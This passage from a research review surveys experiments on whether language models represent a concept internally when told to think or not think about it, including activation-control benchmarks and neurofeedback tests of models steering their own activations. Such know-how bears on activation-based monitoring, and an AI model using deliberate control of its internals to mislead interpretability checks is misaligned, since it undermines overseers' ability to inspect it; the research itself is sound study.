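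Averaged over tokens, all nine models represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. Most were also above baseline when told not to think about it. The gap between the two conditions typically opened in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the very end.

Opus 4.1 showed a very similar gap when the instruction was replaced with a promise, "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded", and a negative counterpart. Other pairs of positive and negative phrases, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller gap or none. In one control, the model would be rewarded or punished if the *user* thought about the word. This had little effect, even though the prompt contains the word, the verb "think" and the reward. The large gap seems to occur only when the model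 itself is supposed to do the thinking.

By the final layer, the reading had fallen back to baseline in Opus 4.1 but was still above it in all the Claude 3 models. Lindsey calls the representation in Opus 4.1 "silent". Since the final vector determines the next word, he compares the Claude 3 result to a "motor impulse", as if the model were partly on the way to saying the word.

But the cosine can fall even if the model keeps the concept. Suppose an activation has a length of 64 and a projection of 6.4 on the aquarium direction, which gives a cosine of 0.1. If later layers add information about the next token until the length is 256, the cosine falls to 0.025 even though the projection is still 6.4. Lindsey suggests a similar explanation, that more capable models may be more confident about the next token, so its representation outweighs the others.

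### The same test on open models

A replication from July 2026 used Lindsey's prompts on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. The researchers supplied the copied sentence as the model's reply, so the text was identical in every condition. They also used a stricter baseline, counting a concept as present only if its cosine lay outside the range that covered 95% of the readings for unrelated concepts. In Gemma 3, a few entries in the residual stream are so large that they dominate any cosine, so the researchers subtracted the average activation on plain copying prompts before measuring.

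All 14 models represented the concept above baseline when told to think about it. When they were told not to, the readings were close to baseline, often slightly above it. The gap between the two conditions again appeared mainly in the second half of the layers. It was somewhat smaller with promises of reward than with direct instructions, and much smaller with the control phrases.

The contrast between fading and lingering concepts was less clear than in the Claude models. Fading was clearest in the two largest Qwen3 models the researchers tested, but it also depended on the word. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, "mirrors" faded by the final layer but "denim" did not.

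Lingering concepts also did little to disturb the copying. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models gave the correct sentence a high probability under both instructions, except at the last token. Under "think", they often gave a comma or something similar a higher probability there than the full stop, as if the sentence were going to continue. This might be a small sign of a tendency to go on and mention the concept, but many other continuations could also follow a comma.

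To test Lindsey's explanation of the fading, the researchers used the logit lens to find the layers at which a model became confident of the next token. Confidence usually came before the concept faded, as the explanation requires. But in most models, words for which confidence came later did not tend to fade later. The confidence layer varied little from word to word, which makes a correlation hard to detect, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against the explanation.

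### How finely models can follow the instruction

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned the copying task into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used raw projections instead of cosines and included prompts with no instruction to think about anything. Most of their measures are based on the sensitivity index $d'$, which expresses a difference in units of the usual variation between readings:

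$$d' = \frac{\bar r_{\text{think}} - \bar r_{\text{none}}}{\sigma}$$

A $d'$ of 2 means that the instruction raised the average reading by two standard deviations. The benchmark has six measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | "Think about" with no instruction | A rise in every model |
| Suppress | "Do not think about" with no instruction | Most models return to baseline, but hardly any go below it |
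| Dial rank | Requested intensities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 4 | Most models put them in the right order |
| Temporal control | The part of the sentence named in the instruction with the rest | Varies widely, most reliable for the end |
| Coverage | "Think about" with no instruction, on the type of word where the effect is weakest | Reasonably strong in most models |
| Layer targeting | The layer named in the instruction with other layers | No effect in any model |

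The results on intensity and timing are hard to explain by the mere presence of the concept's word in the prompt. A prompt that says "at intensity 4 out of 4" contains the word "bread" just as often as one that says "at intensity 1 out of 4". Intensity instructions in words were less reliable than numerical ones, as "Think intensely about" raised the reading in some models and lowered it in others.

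Kowalski and colleagues combined the six measures into a single score by taking their geometric mean and rescaling it so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 25 models scored between 0.059 and 0.538. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the oldest and smallest models in the test, scored highest, and the two lowest scores came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models.

A score of 0.538 is better than it looks, because almost every model is near chance on two of the six measures. If, for illustration, chance on each measure counts as 0.5 and perfection as 1, a model that was perfect on four measures and at chance on two would have a geometric mean of $0.5^{2/6} \approx 0.79$. Rescaling so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1 gives about 0.59. The score also gives no credit for a return to baseline under "do not think", although the instruction literally requires no more than that.

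Averaged over 20 of the models, the effect of "think about" was strongest on punctuation and on determiners such as "the", and so was the effect that remained under "do not think". This pattern was not visible in Lindsey's 16 examples. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens have spare capacity, because copying a noun or verb constrains its activation more tightly. The work on function tokens suggests that models may already use commas and articles to gather information from earlier text. These positions would then also collect more of the instruction, which would produce the same pattern.

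Copying is very easy, so Kowalski and colleagues also gave Gemma 3 27B polynomials to factorise while telling it to think about one of 30 concepts. They measured how much the reading for that concept rose and subtracted the average rise for the other 29, since the instruction might raise concept readings in general. The problems had five levels of difficulty, and the model's accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest to 11% on the hardest. The corrected rise shrank slightly as the problems got harder, and on the hardest ones it was no longer clearly above zero. Thinking about a concept did not make the answers less accurate.

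### Silent arithmetic and counting

In these experiments, the prompt supplies the word the researchers look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also includes tests where the model has to work something out. Gurnee and colleagues checked the J-lens while Claude models copied or read text with a second task in mind.

In the simplest test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the top word in the reading was "orange" over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared as well. The prompt contained neither word. Other layers gave "imagine", "thinking" and "focused", which describe the task more than the fruit. In the last few layers, the reading switched to "edly", the next token of the sentence.

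When the model was told to evaluate 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the words at "ook" followed the order of the calculation. "Arithmetic" and "math" appeared in earlier layers, followed by "nine" and then "seven". In a third test, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, the J-lens showed "forty" and near misses such as 39 and 41. The model had to compute these results and could not have copied them from the prompt. However, a model may calculate 3² − 2 just from seeing it, so "seven" does not prove that the instruction to concentrate was needed.

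Gurnee and colleagues repeated the tests over many prompts. For categories like fruit and for arithmetic, they counted a trial as a success if the target was the top word at any layer and any position in the copy. This criterion is generous, but the success rate was still about zero when the prompt didn't mention the task. With the instruction, the target appeared in a substantial share of trials. For counting, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true line width in Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on how the prompt worded the request.

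They also gave the model two silent tasks at once. When it had to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, words for one were in the top ten at 46% of the tokens where words for the other were. This overlap was 53% when they compared readings from separate prompts, so the two concepts hardly affected each other. A concept and an arithmetic answer did interfere with each other. Their overlap was only 9%, compared with 29% across separate prompts. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the copy in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the arithmetic was the only silent task.

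### Does the ability grow with the model?

The studies disagree about whether more capable models show a larger effect.

| Study | Measure | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, nine Claude models | Difference in cosine between "think" and "don't think" | Typically larger in earlier, less capable models |
| July 2026 replication, 14 open models | The same difference, relative to its variation between sentences | No clear trend with size |
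| Kowalski and colleagues, 25 open models | Score combining six measures | No link to size |
| Gurnee and colleagues, Claude models | How often the target is the top word in the J-lens | Tends to rise with size |

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Cosines from different models are not on a common scale. Arithmetic and counting also require the model to get the right answer, which larger models do more often regardless of how well they keep a concept active. A larger model might also represent more of the concept in a form that the J-lens can detect, without representing it more strongly overall.

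Model size and release date are also hard to separate. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a forum post about the 25-model benchmark, reports that in five of the seven model families, the newest model scored lowest. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that newer models do more of their thinking outside these activations, but the benchmark cannot test this.

### Tags that attract attention heads

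Lindsey finds it unsurprising that the model represents the concept at all while copying the sentence. Some attention heads probably look at earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately and carry a little of everything forward. It is harder to explain why "think" has more effect than "don't think". Lindsey proposes that the model computes how much attention a token or sentence deserves and stores the result as a tag, which then attracts or repels attention heads.

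The formula for attention weights shows how this could work. A head at position $n$ has a query vector $q_n$, every earlier position $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, and, leaving out a scaling factor, the weight on position $j$ is

$$A_{nj} = \frac{e^{\,q_n\cdot k_j}}{\sum_{i\le n} e^{\,q_n\cdot k_i}}$$

Suppose a head gives "aquariums" 1% of its attention. A tag that adds 2 to $q_n\cdot k_j$ would raise this to about 6.9%, and a tag that subtracts 2 would lower it to about 0.14%. The head would copy about fifty times as much of the aquarium vector with the first tag as with the second. The attention weight can never be exactly zero, which fits the trace of the concept that often remains when the model is told "don't think".

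The incentive prompts limit where the tag can be. In "Think about aquariums", the activation at "aquariums" can already contain the effect of "think". But in "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded", the model processes "aquariums" before the words that promise a reward or threaten a punishment, so the activation at "aquariums" cannot contain the right tag. The model must either store the concept and its tag together at a later token, such as the full stop, or store the promise of reward somewhere that affects the queries during copying. Lindsey's proposal allows for the first option, since it includes tagging whole sentences as well as tokens.

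A mechanism like this would be simple. The effect occurs in a model with 270 million parameters and shows no clear trend as models grow, as one would expect if it does not depend on sophisticated self-monitoring. But nobody has yet found the heads or the tags, so the only evidence for the proposal is that it fits the observations.

### A stored description of the task

A commenter on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* argued that a model may only be keeping track of what the user asked for. It could store that the side topic is bread, that the requested strength is 4 and that the instruction applies to the end of the sentence, and use this as it writes. If told "Don't think about bread", the model would have to store bread as something to avoid, possibly along a different direction from the one it uses for a topic. A low reading for bread would then not mean that the model had stopped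 representing the concept.

The concept vectors make this objection stronger. Researchers record them just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", so the vectors are likely to represent the user's interest in bread as well as bread itself. "Think about bread" also signals that interest, which would raise the reading even if the model represented nothing else about bread. Vectors from texts that only describe bread would help to separate the concept from the user's interest in it.

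The researchers behind the post replied that they had difficulty seeing the difference, and that a stored task representation was within the spirit of what they wanted to measure. The commenter thought that "control" was then too strong a word. The disagreement is partly about wording, but an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that the distinction has consequences. They gave a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose by several standard deviations in the J-lens. The output of a probe for the programming language, with its J-space component removed, hardly changed, whereas real Python code changed it a lot. The same happened with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction changed what the model was ready to say about the code, while most of its encoding of the code stayed the same.

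Preparing to answer a question can have a similar effect, even when the prompt doesn't mention thinking. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues placed one of two questions before the same passage. When they asked for the next word, the model chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens while the model read the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the J-lens at three positions in the passage, even though the passage does not contain that word.

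Tags and stored tasks are compatible. A stored task could determine how strongly a word is tagged, and attention heads could bring the concept forward accordingly. Both seem necessary to explain the timing results, because a fixed tag on "bread" would have the same effect at the beginning of a sentence as at the end.

### Control without a named concept

A model with deliberate control over its activations should be able to move them towards a goal even if the prompt contains no named concept to retrieve. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by adapting neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a signal derived from it.

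In one experiment, researchers told a model to raise or lower a score, computed the score from the model's activations on a sentence, and reported it to the model after every turn. They used 42 different scores, most designed to have no obvious connection with the meaning of the text. On each scale, the middle 98% of a set of ordinary sentences covered 100 points.

When the models could choose their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its scores by 24 points within 20 turns and Qwen3.5 27B by 11, while three other models barely moved theirs. A model can do this by noticing which sentences score well, so Baldelli and colleagues also had each model write sentences for the others while seeing scores from the other model's activations. Gemma and Qwen moved those scores about as much as their own. There was no evidence that access to its own activations helped a model choose sentences.

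A second experiment therefore fixed the sentence and supplied it as the reply for 30 turns. The activations could now change only through the way the model processed the conversation. Some sessions reported real scores and others random numbers. If $\tau$ is the average score with real feedback minus the average with random feedback, control is

$$\tau_{\text{raise}} - \tau_{\text{lower}}$$

This difference is positive only if genuine feedback helps the model move the score in the requested direction. Seven of the ten models showed no control. The other three, Qwen3.5 27B, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, showed some, but the difference was at most 2 points. Telling the models how the researchers calculated the score rarely helped.

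All of the models in the copying experiments responded when the prompt named a concept, but most of those in the feedback experiment could not use a score alone. The difference is large, although the scales are not directly comparable. It suggests that the response depends mostly on the name, as it would if the model retrieved the concept from the prompt. Three models did show small effects in the feedback experiment, so they may have some more general control.

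The failure to target layers is weaker evidence, because models have little opportunity to learn from text which layer is which, and a later layer cannot change an earlier one. Kowalski and colleagues point out that restricting the effect of an instruction to one layer may be especially hard for a transformer, since the effect appears mostly in the second half of the network. Lindsey does not claim that instructed attention requires awareness of internal states.

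### Why training would produce an ability nobody trained for

The person who ran the Ember test could not see what in training would have rewarded a model for thinking about flowers on request. Rewarding it for *talking* about flowers on request may be enough. In ordinary text, a question about flowers usually has an answer about flowers, so a model predicts the answer better if it retrieves the concept from the question. Lindsey suspects that models use the same mechanism when told to "think about" something.

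Retrieving the concept during an unrelated copying task has no such benefit, but training does little to prevent it. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 99.9%, its loss on that token is about 0.001 nats, so removing the concept of aquariums from its activations could reduce the loss by at most that much. Training would mainly discourage the concept from reaching the output. In some models, the concept fades in the last layers, as expected if training did not suppress the earlier activity.

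Text also describes people who think about one thing while doing another. If a character on a train can't stop thinking about a letter, the letter will probably matter again, even if the next two paragraphs describe the view. A model that keeps representing the letter through those paragraphs can predict its return more easily. Lindsey suggests that modelling characters' mental states may explain a related ability to report a "thought" separately from the text the model has read. Such modelling could also prepare a model to treat itself as someone doing one task while thinking about something else.

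If these explanations are right, the ability should develop during ordinary pre-training, before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. Kowalski and colleagues tested checkpoints of two Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from throughout training. The benchmark score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pre-training to about 0.38 by the end. After post-training, it was 0.42 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.40 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Most of the increase therefore came from learning to predict text. These figures have no error bars, and a general improvement in following instructions could explain much of the rise.

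Post-training can also reduce the effect. In the July replication's Tulu 3 models, the gap between "think" and "don't think" shrank at both sizes after direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. Tulu is only one family, but the decline makes it less likely that post-training strengthens instructed attention.

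## How to tell topical activation from instructed attention

The prompt "Think about flowers while you write" contains the word "flowers", suggests that flowers may come up again, makes the model more likely to write about them, and instructs it to think about them. Any of these could raise the measured activation for flowers. To find out which did, a researcher has to vary one at a time and keep the others the same.

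### Five causes and the comparisons that separate them

| Why flowers might be active | Comparison that isolates this cause |
|---|---|
| The model has just read the word | A text that mentions flowers in passing, with the same text without the word |
| The text implies flowers without naming them | A text about a garden, with a text about something else, neither of which contains the word |
| The model is about to write the word | Positions where "flowers" could come next, with positions in the same sentence where it could not |
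| The prompt says to hold flowers in mind | That instruction, with a bare mention of flowers |
| The prompt says to avoid flowers | The prohibition, with the same bare mention |

Topical activation can come from reading a word or from reading text that implies it, and it lasts for a different length of time in each case. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues had a model read lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at every comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the range where the lens gives meaningful readings. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at any one comma, and older ones dropped out. In lists from a single category, such as animals, nearly all the words in the category were present after the first few had been read, including animals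 the model had not yet reached. When the category changed, the old category's words disappeared within a few words.

A concept that the model is about to write is harder to isolate. Supplying the reply in advance keeps the model from writing "flowers", but its activations can still reflect preparation to write the word. J-lens readings in late layers are especially ambiguous because they turn into predictions of the next token.

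### Six prompts about flowers

Suppose a prompt contains a short paragraph and then asks the model to copy a sentence about a lift stopped between two floors. The researcher supplies the copied sentence as the model's reply, so the reply is identical every time, and measures how strongly the model represents flowers on the reply's tokens.

| Condition | Paragraph | Line before the copying task |
|---|---|---|
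| No mention | Tax returns | None |
| Garden | Soil, bees and pruning, without the word "flowers" | None |
| Bare mention | Tax returns | "The shop next door sells flowers." |
| Think | Tax returns | "Think about flowers while you copy." |
| Ignore | Tax returns | "Flowers are irrelevant to this task." |
| Swap | Tax returns | "Think about cheese while you copy." |

The next table gives the flowers reading that each of four hypotheses predicts, relative to the no-mention prompt. Each column assumes that only one hypothesis is true, but several may be true at once, and their effects would combine.

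| Condition | Only the word matters | The model estimates what will come up | The instruction has its own effect | Any request to think raises every concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | Reference | Reference | Reference | Reference |
| Garden | Same | Higher | Same | Same |
| Bare mention | Higher | Slightly higher | Same | Same |
| Think | As high as bare mention | Higher than bare mention | Higher | Higher |
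| Ignore | As high as bare mention | At or below bare mention | Same or lower | Same |
| Swap | Same | Same | Same | As high as "think" |

If telling the model to think about a concept gives a higher reading than merely mentioning it, the word alone cannot explain the effect. If asking the model to think about cheese instead of flowers raises the cheese reading and leaves the flower reading at the reference level, the effect is also specific to the concept named. The Ember experimenter proposed this swap, but it cannot replace the bare mention because it also changes the word in the prompt.

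The readings on the tax paragraph must be identical in all five conditions that use it, which provides a built-in check. The paragraph comes before the line that varies, and a transformer's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token.

The six prompts do not fully separate an estimate of the topic from a response to the instruction, since either would produce a higher reading under "think" than under the bare mention. A garden effect would show that the model estimates topics, but not that this estimate explains the effect of "think". A seventh prompt would help: "After this sentence, we will talk about flowers." It makes flowers at least as likely to come up again as the "think" prompt does, without asking the model to think about them while copying. If "think" still gives a higher reading, the expectation that flowers will come up again is not enough to explain its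 effect.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran a version of the swap with images. They showed Gemma 3 27B a picture of one object and had it write "This is a photo of a" followed by that object's name. The prompt told the model to imagine a second object, told it not to think about that object, or gave no such instruction. Across 150 concepts, the reading for the second object was higher under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95 to 99% of concepts at layers 37 to 61. For an unrelated third concept, the figure was 35 to 59%, with neither instruction consistently higher, so a general rise in concept readings cannot explain the result. Both instructions name the second object, so this comparison does not measure the effect of mentioning the object without an instruction.

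### Gemma 3 27B with and without the word

A July 2026 study tested the same model, using only text, under three conditions: "think about", "don't think about" and no mention. It used Lindsey's copying task with 50 concepts and 50 sentences, which gave 2,500 replies for each of the two instructions. The no-mention prompt is the same for every concept, so it needed only 50 replies, one per sentence, bringing the total across all three conditions to 5,050.

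Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of the 2,500 replies under "think" and in only 4 under "don't think". In most of the 712, it worked the concept into the sentence. Excluding every concept-sentence pair with an inexact copy left 1,784 pairs. The researcher expected the exclusions to weaken the measured effect, if anything, because the model may have represented the concept most strongly in the excluded cases. The failures also show that the instruction made Gemma more likely to *write* about the concept, which could separately cause a high reading.

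In the remaining pairs, "think" raised the reading on nearly every token in typical examples. The rise began around layer 30 of 62 and levelled off above layer 40. "Don't think" raised the reading only slightly above the one without any mention, by at most a tenth as much as "think" did.

Kowalski and colleagues found similar results in this model using raw projections. "Think about" raised the average reading by 6.08 standard deviations over a prompt without the concept, while "do not think about" lowered it by only 0.17, even at the layer where it worked best. In the later layers, the cosine stayed above the baseline under "do not think", but the activations were shorter, which brought the projection back towards the baseline. Whether a small trace of the concept remains therefore depends partly on whether one measures the cosine or the projection.

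The July study also found that the reading for a concept was higher at positions where the concept's word could come next. In "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", for example, the reading for "blood" was high after "They watched the" and lower after "sunset", where "blood" could not come next. The difference between "think" and "don't think" was also largest at positions where the word could follow. This suggests that part of the instruction's effect is to prepare the model to say the word. That is probably not the whole explanation, because Kowalski and colleagues found that the effect was also strong on punctuation, where a noun such as "bread" is seldom the next word.

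### Why three instruments gave three sizes

In the July study, the effect of "think" appeared tiny when measured with the concept vector. The researcher measured the cosines for 99 unrelated words on the same activations and drew a band one standard deviation either side of their average. The target concept's cosines lay almost entirely within this band under both instructions, whereas in Lindsey's published example from Claude Opus 4.1 they lay outside it.

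The researcher also selected up to five SAE features for each concept. These features fired under "think" and almost never under "don't think", most clearly at layer 40. The researcher gives no summary figures for them because he or she had checked only a few by hand.

The third instrument was a natural language autoencoder, which described the activation at every token of the reply for 8 concepts and 16 sentences. In the "think" condition, one description mentioned a "literary meditation on blood and mortality". In the other two conditions, the same token was described as part of a grammar lesson or a sentence-completion exercise. GPT-4.1 then scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the concept.

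| Condition | Average score per token | Average of the highest score in each reply |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Don't think | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Think | 54.4 | 91.4 |

The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the effect with. The band reflects how much unrelated concepts differ from one another, including differences that have nothing to do with the prompt. As a made-up example, suppose the cosines of unrelated concepts have a standard deviation of 0.03, and "think" raises the cosine for blood from 0.010 to 0.018. The rise is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so it falls within the band. But if the cosine for blood varies by only 0.0015 between sentences when blood isn't mentioned, the same rise is more than five times as large as that variation. The figure of 6.08 from Kowalski and colleagues uses variation between sentences. An effect can therefore be small compared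 with the differences between concepts and still be very reliable.

The researcher suspected that the effect looked weaker in Gemma than in Claude because Claude's activations have more dimensions. It may also have looked weaker because a few very large entries in Gemma's residual stream dominate its cosines unless one subtracts the average activation.

The autoencoder scores err in the other direction, exaggerating the contrast. GPT-4.1 scored how clearly a description referred to blood, not how strongly the activation represented it. A modest change in the activation could turn a description of a grammar exercise into one of a poem about blood. The scores of 54.4 and 1.2 show that the two conditions are easy to tell apart, but not that the concept is 45 times as strong in one as in the other. SAE features also tend to exaggerate differences, because an SAE sets any reading below a feature's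 threshold to zero.

The results also depended on the concept vector. Vectors from "Tell me about" prompts barely distinguished texts about an unnamed concept from unrelated texts. With such a vector, the garden prompt might give no reading for flowers even if the model represented them. The researcher got better vectors by recording activations at the word itself in four short sentences. These vectors generally showed a larger effect of "think", so the effect is less likely to come only from the user's interest in hearing about the concept.

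### How much a bare mention does

The July study had no condition that mentioned the concept without an instruction. Gurnee and colleagues reported such a condition in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In their copying task, they compared four kinds of prompt, each in five to eight wordings.

| Prompt | Example | How often the target reached the top of the J-lens |
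|---|---|---|
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | On most trials |
| Mention | X appears with no instruction attached | Only modestly less often than under "focus" |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as under "mention" |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below "mention" in every model |

These results come from the category and arithmetic tasks. Results differed for counting the characters in a line, perhaps because that task is harder to do and harder to describe in a prompt. The arithmetic result confirms that a model can work out an expression such as 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, even if the prompt only mentions the expression.

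By this measure, most of what "focus" adds to a prompt without the target comes from naming it. However, the measure makes large differences look small. A trial counted as a success if the target was the top word at any layer and any position. Suppose, for illustration, that the target has a 20% chance of reaching the top at each of 12 copied tokens after a bare mention and a 60% chance after an instruction to focus. If the tokens are independent, the success rates are

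$$1-0.8^{12}\approx 93\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.4^{12}\approx 99.998\%$$

The threefold difference per token has almost vanished. The gap also narrows, though less sharply, in the autoencoder scores for Gemma. "Think" scored about 45 times as high as "don't think" on the average token, but only about 9 times as high on the highest-scoring token in each reply. So a bare mention may prime a concept almost as often as an instruction to focus does, but much less strongly and for less time.

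### What the baselines contained

The word "baseline" has different meanings in these studies.

| Study | Baseline | Is the concept's word in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Copying with no side task | No |
| Kowalski and colleagues | The same prompt without the instruction | No |
| July study of Gemma 3 27B | The same prompt without the instruction | No |
| Lindsey | Readings for unrelated words on the same activations | Yes |
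| 14-model replication | The range of 95% of readings for unrelated concepts | Yes |

The prompt for Gurnee and colleagues' "no-instruction" baseline must have left out the target, rather than mentioning it without an instruction. The target almost never appeared in the J-lens under this baseline, whereas a bare mention made it appear on most trials.

The 14-model replication included several prompts that mention the concept without giving an instruction, such as "There is such thing as aquariums" and "There is no such thing as aquariums", each followed by the sentence to copy. The gap between such positive and negative wordings was small, but it would be small whether both activated the concept strongly or neither activated it at all. To measure the effect of the mention itself, one would need to compare each wording with a prompt that leaves the word out.

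### Whether the results conflict

The effect of a prohibition, measured against no mention, has two parts:

$$r_{\text{don't}}-r_{\text{none}}=(r_{\text{mention}}-r_{\text{none}})+(r_{\text{don't}}-r_{\text{mention}})$$

Here $r$ is the reading for the concept under each prompt. In Gemma the total is close to zero, either because naming the concept does very little or because naming it raises the reading and the prohibition lowers it by about the same amount. The July study cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it does not contradict the finding that merely mentioning a concept has a strong effect in Claude models.

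The studies disagree about how much a model represents a target it has been told not to think about. In Claude models, the target appeared in the J-lens about as often under "don't think" as after a bare mention, far above the near-zero baseline. In Gemma, the readings under "don't think" were almost the same as with no mention.

The choice of measurement method does not seem to explain this. Kowalski and colleagues applied the J-lens to 13 open models, and in 11 of them the concept appeared in the top ten on fewer than 10% of "do not think" trials. Their criterion also differed, since they looked only at the most responsive layer for each concept and used a longer list of words. But Lindsey had already found, using cosines, that most Claude models still represent a concept above baseline when told not to think about it.

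The wording doesn't seem to be responsible either. The 14-model replication tried the "focus", "ignore" and stronger "do not think" prompts from Gurnee and colleagues, and they changed the cosine no more than Lindsey's original wording did. In those models, "don't think" already left the cosine close to baseline, so "ignore" could lower it little further.

The simplest explanation is that prohibitions work better in many open models than in Claude. To confirm this, someone would have to run the bare-mention condition on Gemma and compare "don't think" with no mention on Claude, using the same measure for both models.

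### The white bear effect

People told to suppress a thought can have it more often than people given no instruction. Psychologists call this the white bear effect, after a 1987 experiment in which Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel in language models, because the target appeared in the J-lens more often under the "ignore" instruction than under the baseline.

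That comparison includes the effect of naming the target. Showing that the prohibition itself backfires would require a higher reading under "don't think" than after a mention alone. Gurnee and colleagues found these two about equal, and the reading under "ignore" was lower than both. So the prohibition failed to remove a concept that the prompt had introduced, but there is no evidence that it made the concept more active than naming it alone would have.

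Some open models told not to think about a concept still represent it more strongly than they do under a baseline prompt that leaves it out, but others do not. In Qwen 3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, the reading under "do not think" was 0.35 standard deviations above the baseline at the layer where suppression worked best, compared with 10.93 under "think about". In Gemma 4 31B, the reading rose by 1.38 standard deviations under "think about" and fell 1.45 below the baseline under "do not think". Leaving the concept out of the prompt could not produce such a fall, so the prohibition itself must have had an effect in this model. However, the figures for both models come from whichever layer showed the largest effect, so they somewhat overstate it.

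In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told models either to think about a concept or not to think about it, using 40 concepts that were mostly famous names such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Under both instructions, the concept reached the top five in the J-lens at some copied token on nearly every trial, but the words that appeared alongside it differed. Under the prohibition, words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% of trials in the post-trained model and 17% in the base model, while "damn" appeared on 82% and 30%. These words never appeared under "think about" in either model.

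Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure to suppress the thought. They acknowledge that the prohibition itself could instead produce these words, whether or not suppression fails. One could test this by using the same prohibition and comparing trials where the concept appears with trials where it doesn't, although the prompts would have to suppress the concept more often than these did. In either case, measuring only the concept would have missed a clear difference between the two instructions.

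### Do instructions change only what a model is ready to say?

A researcher could distinguish topical activation from instructed attention without relying only on the prompts if text and instructions affected different parts of an activation. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that they do. When a model was told to imagine that JavaScript code was Python, the instruction changed the J-lens reading but hardly moved a probe with its J-space component removed. Across the four properties they tested, with 24 examples of each, the instruction shifted the probe by at most about one standard deviation, while text that actually had the property shifted it by three to six.

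Conversely, real text in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, yet "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. A high reading on such a probe with a low J-lens rank therefore suggests that the property comes from the text, while a low probe reading with a high J-lens rank suggests an instruction. It is less informative when both are high, because real text sometimes raises the J-lens reading too.

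These four properties are not enough to show that instructions change *only* the J-space part. The model was reading text whose language or tense was obvious, so an instruction to imagine something else conflicted with strong evidence. A sentence about a lift gives no evidence for or against flowers, so an instruction to think about flowers might change more of the representation.

The rise in the cosine with a concept vector is not enough to distinguish topical activation from instructed attention, because a change confined to J-space can raise that cosine. The vector's J-space component has a cosine of only about a quarter with the whole vector, but a change of size $s$ along that component still raises the projection on the whole vector by about $s/4$.

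The experiment with images provides some evidence that instructions affect more than verbal representations. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also built concept directions from the model's activations on pictures. At layers 37 to 53, "imagine" gave higher readings along these visual directions than "do not think" for 85 to 93% of concepts. But the instruction may have affected only what the visual and verbal directions have in common, since the two become more alike in deeper layers. The verbal direction closest to a visual one belonged to the same concept in 33% of cases at layer 37 and in 67% at layer 53. A more direct test would be to repeat the copying task with the J-space component removed from each concept vector and check whether "think" still raised the reading.

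### "Avoid bread" and "the topic is bread"

All the comparisons so far assume that a lower reading for a concept means the model represents less of it. That assumption fails if a model stores "avoid bread" along a different direction from "the topic is bread", as the commenter on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* suggested.

Suppose the two directions meet at an angle $\theta$, and the activation contains an amount $m$ of "avoid bread" and none of "the topic is bread". A concept vector for the topic then gives the reading

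$$r = m\cos\theta$$

If the directions are perpendicular, the reading is zero however large $m$ is, and "don't think" gives the same reading as not mentioning the concept. If they point partly in opposite directions, the reading falls below the baseline, as it did in Gemma 4 31B. Successfully suppressing the concept and strongly representing the need to avoid it could therefore produce the same result.

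Gemma 3 27B still had access to the prohibition, even though its average readings under "don't think" were close to those without a mention. The four inexact copies under "don't think" all came from sentences that contained the forbidden concept, and in each the model reworded the sentence to avoid naming it. Given "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" and told not to think about bread, it wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." It could not have done this without information about which concept to avoid.

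However, the information could have stayed at the instruction rather than in the activations of the copied words, and attention heads could have retrieved it when the word "bread" was due. Results from the natural language autoencoder make this somewhat more likely, since the method is not restricted to one direction and its descriptions of the copied tokens still contained almost no trace of the concept. But these descriptions can omit things too, so a separate representation of "avoid bread" could still exist.

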